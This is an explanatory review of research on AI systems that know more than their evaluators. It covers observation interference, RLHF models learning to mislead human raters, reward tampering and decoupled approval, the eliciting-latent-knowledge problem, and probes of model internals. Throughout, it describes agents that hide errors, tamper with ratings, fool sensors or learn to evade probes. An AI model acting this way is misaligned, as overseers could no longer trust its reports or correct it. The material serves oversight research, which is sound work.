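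In the examples so far, agents hid information because their reward differed from what the rater valued. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant without that conflict. The assistant shares the person's goals exactly, but only the person knows what some of them are, and each may see things the other can't. An action counts as observation interference if another action would affect the world and the immediate reward in the same way but give the person a strictly more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense.

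Such an assistant sometimes chooses to reveal errors. In one example, the assistant works on a remote machine with logging turned off and tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person is better off skipping it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, for an average of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the person responds optimally.

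They also find three reasons why an assistant with the person's own goals might reduce what the person sees.

An assistant may hide some information to convey something else it knows. For example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other installed software. If it can't send a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person then knows less about what is available but chooses a version that works. If the assistant can explain the problem in words, it doesn't need to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues still expect such cases in practice, because reading explanations takes time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

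An assistant may also want to learn what the person prefers. Suppose it will later have to choose for them between a computer built for graphics processors (GPUs) and one built for ordinary processors (CPUs). The person is currently choosing between two CPU machines, so the assistant can't learn that preference from their choice. If it makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, it can. This misleads the person, although it serves their goals in the model. Letting the person state the preference removes the incentive to mislead them, but asking before every decision could be a burden.

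Finally, more information can lead people to make more mistakes. In another example, a simulated person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary gives only which setting is better. The person errs more often when the options are closer in value. With the summary, the person chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and averages 3.93. With the manual, the average falls to 3.86, because the person chooses wrongly 27% of the time when the values differ by only 1. The summary's advantage is small and depends on this model of human error.

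In a simulation with five products, the assistant did best by hiding four of them when the person chose almost at random, which in effect made the choice for the person. The downside of hiding products grew as the person chose more carefully, because hiding them also removed information that only the person had.

A gap in what a person sees therefore doesn't establish bad intent. An agent trained with RLHF can hide errors without intending to deceive, since training can reinforce whichever command led to better ratings. An evaluator can learn more from the pattern of what goes missing. If an assistant always removes incompatible versions, a person who knows this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. But if logs are missing only after failures, the omission improves the agent's score without helping the reader. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs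 to interfere when whole policies are compared and the person knows the assistant's policy and responds optimally to it. They also suggest that assistants could tell users when they hide something and let them override it.

### Human raters after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on people, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and now old, to do two tasks. The first was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the second was to write programs. The reward for answers came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. The reward for programs came from the two simplest tests for each problem, because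 a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged each model's output from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it. The 35 people who rated answers had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 students who rated programs had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows the share of all verdicts that were wrong and the false positive rate.

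| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was hardly more accurate. The false positive rates cover only tasks that a model got wrong both before and after training, so easier tasks can't explain the rise. Reduced effort can't explain it either, because raters spent at least as long on the output after training as before.

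The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. One program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

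They presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF, but a later examination of their code casts doubt on whether the training was ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of it, and according to GPT-4o, the missing part was needed to answer the question in 86 to 88% of cases. The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward models could score arguments only by how they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

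The researchers then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering, so the passage might not explain the whole difference from the original set-up. When they kept those changes but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The decline in the original set-up therefore also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

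This failed replication, published in ICLR Blogposts, is also limited. It includes new training results for only one of the three set-ups, and nobody repeated the tests with people. On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, but they didn't retrain the model to see if this mattered. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately because real raters can't check long documents, though their paper doesn't mention this choice.

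The human results still show what can happen when a model trains on verdicts from an evaluator that can't check the facts. The reward model received a question, two answers and an argument, much like the judges in Kumar and colleagues' experiment that assessed claims without the source. The results can't show how often RLHF misleads people when the reward model and the agent have the relevant facts. Anyone who sets up such training can repeat Chandna and colleagues' check by taking some real training examples, exactly as each model receives them, and asking whether the right answer could be worked out from the text.

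### Separating the feedback from the action

One remedy prevents an agent's action from influencing the feedback on that same action. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and others proposed a version called decoupled approval. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the evaluator to approve or reject the other. Training then uses that verdict.

In an invented example, an agent works half the time and tampers with the rating system the other half. The evaluator would honestly rate working 1 and tampering 0, but once the agent tampers, the system records a 10 whichever action it asks about. With ordinary feedback, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled feedback, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so working earns an average of (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 and tampering (0 + 10) / 2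 = 5. Training then favours working, and as tampering becomes rarer, the gap grows towards 1, the difference between the honest ratings.

This assumes that tampering affects the ratings of all actions alike. An agent could break that assumption by rewriting the evaluator's instructions to approve only of tampering. The evaluator must also be able to judge an action before seeing its results. This is possible in the CUDA example, because a rater who knows the command can see that it suppresses errors. But if the airline's agent proposes telling the customer that the refund has gone through, the proposal looks equally good whether or not the refund exists.

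Tom Everitt and others had studied a more general form in 2017, in which an agent can learn the value of one state while it is in another. If the feedback is corrupt in at most q states, it is enough for the agent to receive feedback about each state from more than 2q states, the same condition as for the thermometers. This requires a known limit on how much of the feedback is corrupt. The uncorrupted sources must also be right about the state, so the method offers no protection if the same confident message misleads every rater. Everitt and colleagues later developed belief-based rewards, which also aim to remove the incentive to tamper but need access to the agent's beliefs.

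### Showing raters more

If the rater in the installation example could see the commands as well as the log, silence in the log would no longer be ambiguous. Every policy's apparent return would equal its true return, and training would select the right policy. This assumes that the extra material distinguishes the states that matter and that the rater can use it. Wen and colleagues' raters had the whole passage but only three minutes to read it, and many still accepted wrong answers.

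Fully inspecting every run may take too many resources. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full observations with many partial ones. In the installation example, with an even chance of success and h at 0.5, suppose the rater fully inspects a share a of the runs with silent logs and scores those correctly. Hiding errors then has an apparent return of 4.5 − 1.5a, against 3.5 for logging them, so logging has the higher return only if the rater inspects more than two thirds of the silent runs. With an extra penalty of 37 for each hidden failure found, inspecting more than 5% is enough. Unlike the harsher scale in the airline example, this penalty doesn't fall on honest agents, because the rater can see from a full inspection whether the agent hid a failure. The agent must not be able to predict which runs the rater will inspect, and training has to include enough inspected runs for the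 agent to learn from a rare penalty.

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters ask the agent about things the raters can't see. This requires a way to elicit the agent's beliefs, because an agent trained on such answers could become an evaluation simulator, which says what its evaluator would believe instead of what it believes itself.

### Evaluators that abstain

An evaluator like Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA gives no verdict when it lacks evidence. This makes its verdicts more reliable, but training still has to handle the undecided runs, and the agent can influence how many there are.

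Suppose the chance of success in the installation example is 50%, and an evaluator abstains whenever the log doesn't mention CUDA. If the developer drops the undecided runs from training, an agent that hides errors seems to earn 11 every time, because only its successes get a score. If an abstention counts as 0, hiding errors earns an average of 5.5, compared with 3.5 for logging them, because an abstention scores higher than a logged failure. Hiding errors is the worse choice only if abstentions score below −4.

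A score of −5 would be low enough, but it would also apply to an agent that rightly stops. With a 10% chance of success, stopping would earn −5 and a logged attempt −2.5, so training would again favor attempting an installation that will probably fail. Abstention is therefore safe in training only if the agent can't control when it happens, or if the evaluator can distinguish an agent that removed the evidence from one that had none to leave. In this example, the log would have to record the command, including any instruction to suppress errors, somewhere the agent can't edit.

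## Asking a system that knows more than its evaluator

When a log doesn't show whether an agent hid an error, the evaluator can still ask the agent, as Lang and colleagues suggest. The evaluator can do this even if the report is unreliable and the agent may have tampered with every sensor. To plan its actions, the agent had to predict their effects, so it may hold information that never reached the evaluator. The hard part is training the agent to share that information when nobody can check its answers.

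*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name. Knowledge is "latent" here if it concerns something the person asking can't observe.

### The SmartVault

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the building's complicated defences, so an AI system runs them in three steps.

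1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good judgement, and carries them out.

The search may find a plan that no person can understand, in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake. The predicted video looks perfect, so this plan scores as well as one that protects the diamond. But the predictor could hardly predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft unless its calculations represented the fake. In this sense it "knows" the diamond is gone. If the owner could get a true answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

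Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are worth installing but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough system might defeat all the cameras, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system.

### Two reporters with the same score

The developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They train it on scenes that people fully understand, such as ones where a weaker AI operates the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes people can't understand.

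Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator checks those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the room. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

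Both reporters give the same answers in scenes that people understand, so they get the same score and training on those scenes can't separate them. If people mislabel some of the scenes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. An owner who ends up with the simulator is no better off, since it will answer "yes" when the pedestal holds a fake.

One way to favour the translator is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses would answer correctly throughout training and still miss tampering based on physics that nobody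 understands.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that this failure is likely. In their process, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible case in which it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method. They set this standard because they fear that a method suited to today's systems could stop working with little warning soon after systems surpass people.

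### Keeping some sensors hidden

Another proposal keeps some sensors out of the predictor's training and shows their readings only to the people who label the scenes. Suppose a scale is hidden under the pedestal. The table shows how three reporters would answer when asked whether the diamond is still there.

| Scene | Direct translator | Simulates a person who sees the camera | Simulates a person who sees the camera and scale |
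|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft in full view | no | no | no |
| Theft with a false camera picture | no | yes | no |
| Theft with a false camera picture and a false weight | no | yes | yes |

Without the scale, people can label only the first two scenes correctly, and all three reporters give the same answers on those. Adding the scale lets people label the third scene correctly too, which rules out the reporter that simulates a person watching the camera.

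The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, objects in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that training may produce the reporter in the last column. That reporter predicts what every sensor will show and works out what a person would infer from all of them, which may take little more computation than simulating a person who sees only the camera. The system might find the scale itself or infer its presence from the developers' past actions. It doesn't have to be sure the scale exists, because it can include the scale's likely reading in case someone looks at it.

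John Maxwell, who had proposed a version of this strategy, replied that the developers control the training data. If all of it dates from before they installed the scale, and none of it mentions their plans, the system is unlikely to learn to fool that particular scale. He also sketched a way to remove the incentive:

1. Train a scoring function F(A, C, W) on the actions A, the camera footage C and the scale's readings W, using scenes in which it can get a perfect score only by relying on W.
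2. Replace W with a fixed, uneventful recording W₀, which gives F₁(A, C) = F(A, C, W₀).
3. Use F₁ to train the system that operates the vault.

Since W₀ never changes, the system can't raise its score by fooling the scale. Maxwell calls the idea half-baked. An apparent weakness is that a function that has learned to rely on the scale may use W₀ to rate the diamond as safe whatever the camera shows. F₁ would then give the system little reason to protect the diamond.

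Even if the reply works, it keeps the scale's readings reliable but doesn't make the reporter answer truthfully. The developers can check the scale afterwards to learn whether the diamond is gone, unless the thief left a fake of the same weight. They should check it sparingly, because if they keep discarding designs that the scale shows to be faulty, they will eventually select a faulty one that the scale doesn't detect.

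The Alignment Research Center says its counterexamples are possible but doesn't estimate how probable they are. Hidden sensors are therefore still worth using, since they can expose a reporter that imitates a poorly informed person. But they can't show whether a reporter that passes this check is a translator or a simulator of a better-informed person.

### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it dealt with every counterexample listed so far, a much lower standard than solving the problem. The organisers grouped about 90% of the submissions into a few families and described a counterexample to each family.

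One family of prize-winning proposals rewards a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. The translator's answers should help more, because they contain information about what really happened. But a reporter could turn its answers into a code. For example, if people don't know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can use its answers about the moon to pass information to the second AI, while still answering questions about the diamond as a person would. Simple versions of this trick are easy to block. The organisers regard the harder versions as an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

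Another family penalises abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might make a series of attempts to steal a diamond, each time raising a screen that shows the diamond in front of the camera, faster than before. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator suddenly switches from "no" to "yes", while the translator keeps saying "no". To penalise such jumps, the developers need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is the change in the predictor's internal state. That measure fails if the predictor stores its information as sentences, because adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the translator's answers would seem to jump instead.

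The prize shows that many people looked for a method that works in every imaginable case and that the main approaches all fell short. The counterexamples are thought experiments, so they don't show how often these methods would fail on real systems.

### Truthful answers and honest ones

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They represent the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, which includes the agent's answer and its reward. If a question asks for the value of Y, the answer D is truthful when D = Y. It is honest when no other value seems more probable to the agent:

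P_A(Y = D | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y | observations) for every value y,

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world.

In one example, a football referee decides whether a player is offside by relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake and the referee repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful. His call is also honest but not truthful if he overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes.

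Honesty in this sense can still leave an evaluator poorly informed. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is safe, its honest answer is "yes", although the owner would surely want to know about the 40% chance that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues studied plain assertions because language models usually answer that way. An evaluator who needs to know the risk should ask for a probability.

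Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to identify the right answer. For such an agent, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty, but only if the evaluator can recognise them.

### The code-correctness example

Their main example is an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. Suppose it trains on 1,000 pieces of code and earns a point each time its answer matches the engineer's label. The table uses invented figures to compare an honest agent that can detect every fault with an evaluation simulator (the general form of the human simulator), which answers as the engineer would.

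| Engineer's labels in training | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 20 pieces with a type of fault the engineer always misses | 980 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 20 pieces at random | 980 | 980 |

After training, both agents examine 100 pieces of code, each with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest agent reports every fault, while the simulator calls all 100 pieces correct.

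The second row illustrates Theorem 5.1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent earns the highest possible expected reward however conditions change. An honest agent can't meet that standard here because it loses 20 points for being right.

In the third row, nobody can predict which labels will be wrong, so the correct answer remains the best guess at each label. Friedl and colleagues note that the agent may still have an incentive to be honest when the evaluator's mistakes are pure noise. Whether an engineer's mistakes follow a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are.

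Theorem 5.2 covers the first row. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Both agents would get a perfect score in training, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score doesn't help the developer tell which one was produced. A developer who gave the two agents even odds before training should still give them even odds after a million correct answers of the same kind.

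### How far the theorems go

Friedl and colleagues say in their abstract that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem itself includes the condition about indifference. That condition matters because training algorithms tend to find some solutions more easily than others, often simpler ones. An algorithm that does this isn't indifferent, even if its feedback depends only on behaviour. It might favour the honest agent if reporting the truth about code is simpler than modelling the engineer's blind spots, and the simulator if the reverse is true. Christiano and colleagues examined several ways to push training towards the translator and found a counterexample to each, but the theorem doesn't rule out a method that works.

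Theorem 5.2 also gives no probabilities. It would hold if training produced a simulator once in a million attempts or nearly every time.

Theorem 5.1 predicts a failure only for agents that maximise their reward perfectly. Real systems don't, which can help the evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels but avoided some of the weaker model's errors. They expect systematic errors, such as rewarding agreement with the user, to be harder to avoid. The theorem also assumes that the agent makes a single decision and that its answer doesn't affect the reward by first changing the world.

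Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If nothing in the SmartVault's model corresponded to a diamond, it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer about the diamond.

Harris and colleagues tried to avoid the simulator without looking inside the model. In their method, each training prompt describes the evaluator, including its weaknesses. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. In one test, a small model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. During training, it earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on the evaluator. After training, the prompt described an evaluator that gave no points for accepting a wrong sum. Models trained this way were right 73.8% of the time on average, compared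 with 51.5% for models trained without the descriptions, although the models in three of the nine runs kept agreeing with users.

Harris and colleagues present this as a small proof of concept. The test was easier than the SmartVault because honesty earned more in many of the training cases. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than accepting it. The developers could also check every sum themselves.

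### Reading the answer from inside the model

The theorems do not rule out methods that examine a model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. Roger and colleagues used probes to look for signs of tampering. Researchers can also use probes to try to read the answer to a question directly from a model's internal activity.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then tested whether probes could still find the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. As an invented example, if the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.95 without "Bob" and 0.15 with it, a probe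 that recovered 75% of the difference would have an AUROC of 0.75 when "Bob" appeared.

A probe of a model's internal activity is sometimes much more accurate than the model's own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on whether conclusions follow from their premises. The model said "yes" to all 1,200 questions, half of which called for a "no", so it was right 50% of the time. A probe was right 89.8% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.964, even though its training data contained no arguments with the same structure. The model couldn't turn what it had computed into an answer, but it wasn't hiding anything from an evaluator. The researchers also had the correct answers with which to train the probe.

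*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that an evaluator can use without being able to label the questions. The method searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict from one another. One test gave the model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. People were right 60% of the time. The method was right 80% of the time, as often as a model given the true labels. This is close to the case of a system that knows more than its evaluator, because the model did much better than the people who would have supervised it.

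However, the method can only recover a distinction that already stands out to the model. It did no better than chance when the target was a preference for poems that mention the sun.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. They used two older models, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and various methods based on probes or prompts. Some used no labels, while others trained on labelled easy questions in the hope that the training would carry over to hard ones.

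In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from a pair. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were correct.

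A third test involved computer commands that were either safe or malicious. Someone looking for rare attacks will mostly have safe examples, so Canavan and colleagues made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. Only one method then had an AUROC above 0.75, a probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Surprisingly, a probe trained on number comparisons can recognise malicious commands at all, but an operator who had tried it on one model would have had little idea how well it would work on the other.

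Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. The methods' confidence was about as high on the value judgements as on the maths, so it doesn't reliably show which questions the model can answer.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models, called oracles, trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal activity. In one test, the researchers taught models facts about invented people. The models stated the facts more than 80% of the time when asked open questions, but answered only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about them correctly. For two model families, the oracle answered the yes-or-no questions more accurately than the model whose activity it was reading.

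This makes an oracle a real version of the SmartVault reporter, with the same weakness. If its training covers only facts people can check, a high score doesn't show how it will handle facts they can't. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts, which might include the information an auditor needs.

### Truth, or what people would say

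A language model learns to predict what people write, so it probably represents what people believe as well as what is true. A probe trained on answers that people got right can't distinguish the two, because they agree throughout its training data. The probe might therefore read off what a person would say, which would make it another human simulator.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to recognise true statements and another to recognise falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. The two probes were nearly orthogonal, so a change in one reading has almost no effect on the other. This suggests that the truth probe was not simply measuring what people of that era would have accepted. But people today know that those beliefs were false, so the probe could still be measuring what people would say now. The researchers also caution that it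 may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief.

Conversation can also change what a probe reads from a model. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied dialogues in which a probe's reading of one 7-billion-parameter model changed with the answer the model kept. The paper also cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another model's internal representation of whether a claim was true. The second model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have been reading what the model would go along with. Either way, an evaluator who wants an independent check should be careful about probing a model after someone has argued with it.

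A more direct test uses questions that people tend to get wrong but whose answers are now known. Suppose an engineer mislabelled 100 of 200 pieces of code, and extensive testing later revealed the right labels. A probe that predicts the engineer's beliefs would get all 100 wrong, while one that detects the truth would get them right. If a probe got 90 of them right, it would be doing more than predicting the engineer's beliefs.

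Even that probe could be reproducing the judgments of a more careful engineer, like the reporter that imitates a person who also sees the scale. The test includes only questions that somebody eventually settled, so the probe's error rate on questions that nobody can settle is unknown. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures on those questions could go unnoticed until the method fails catastrophically.

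A probe can still help an evaluator choose which cases to inspect by flagging those where it disagrees with the model's answer. Inspection can sometimes settle what the probe can't. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its agent from a developer usually lacks. The probe also becomes less reliable if the developer rewards the model for passing it, because the model can then learn to fool it, as it can any other evaluator used in training.
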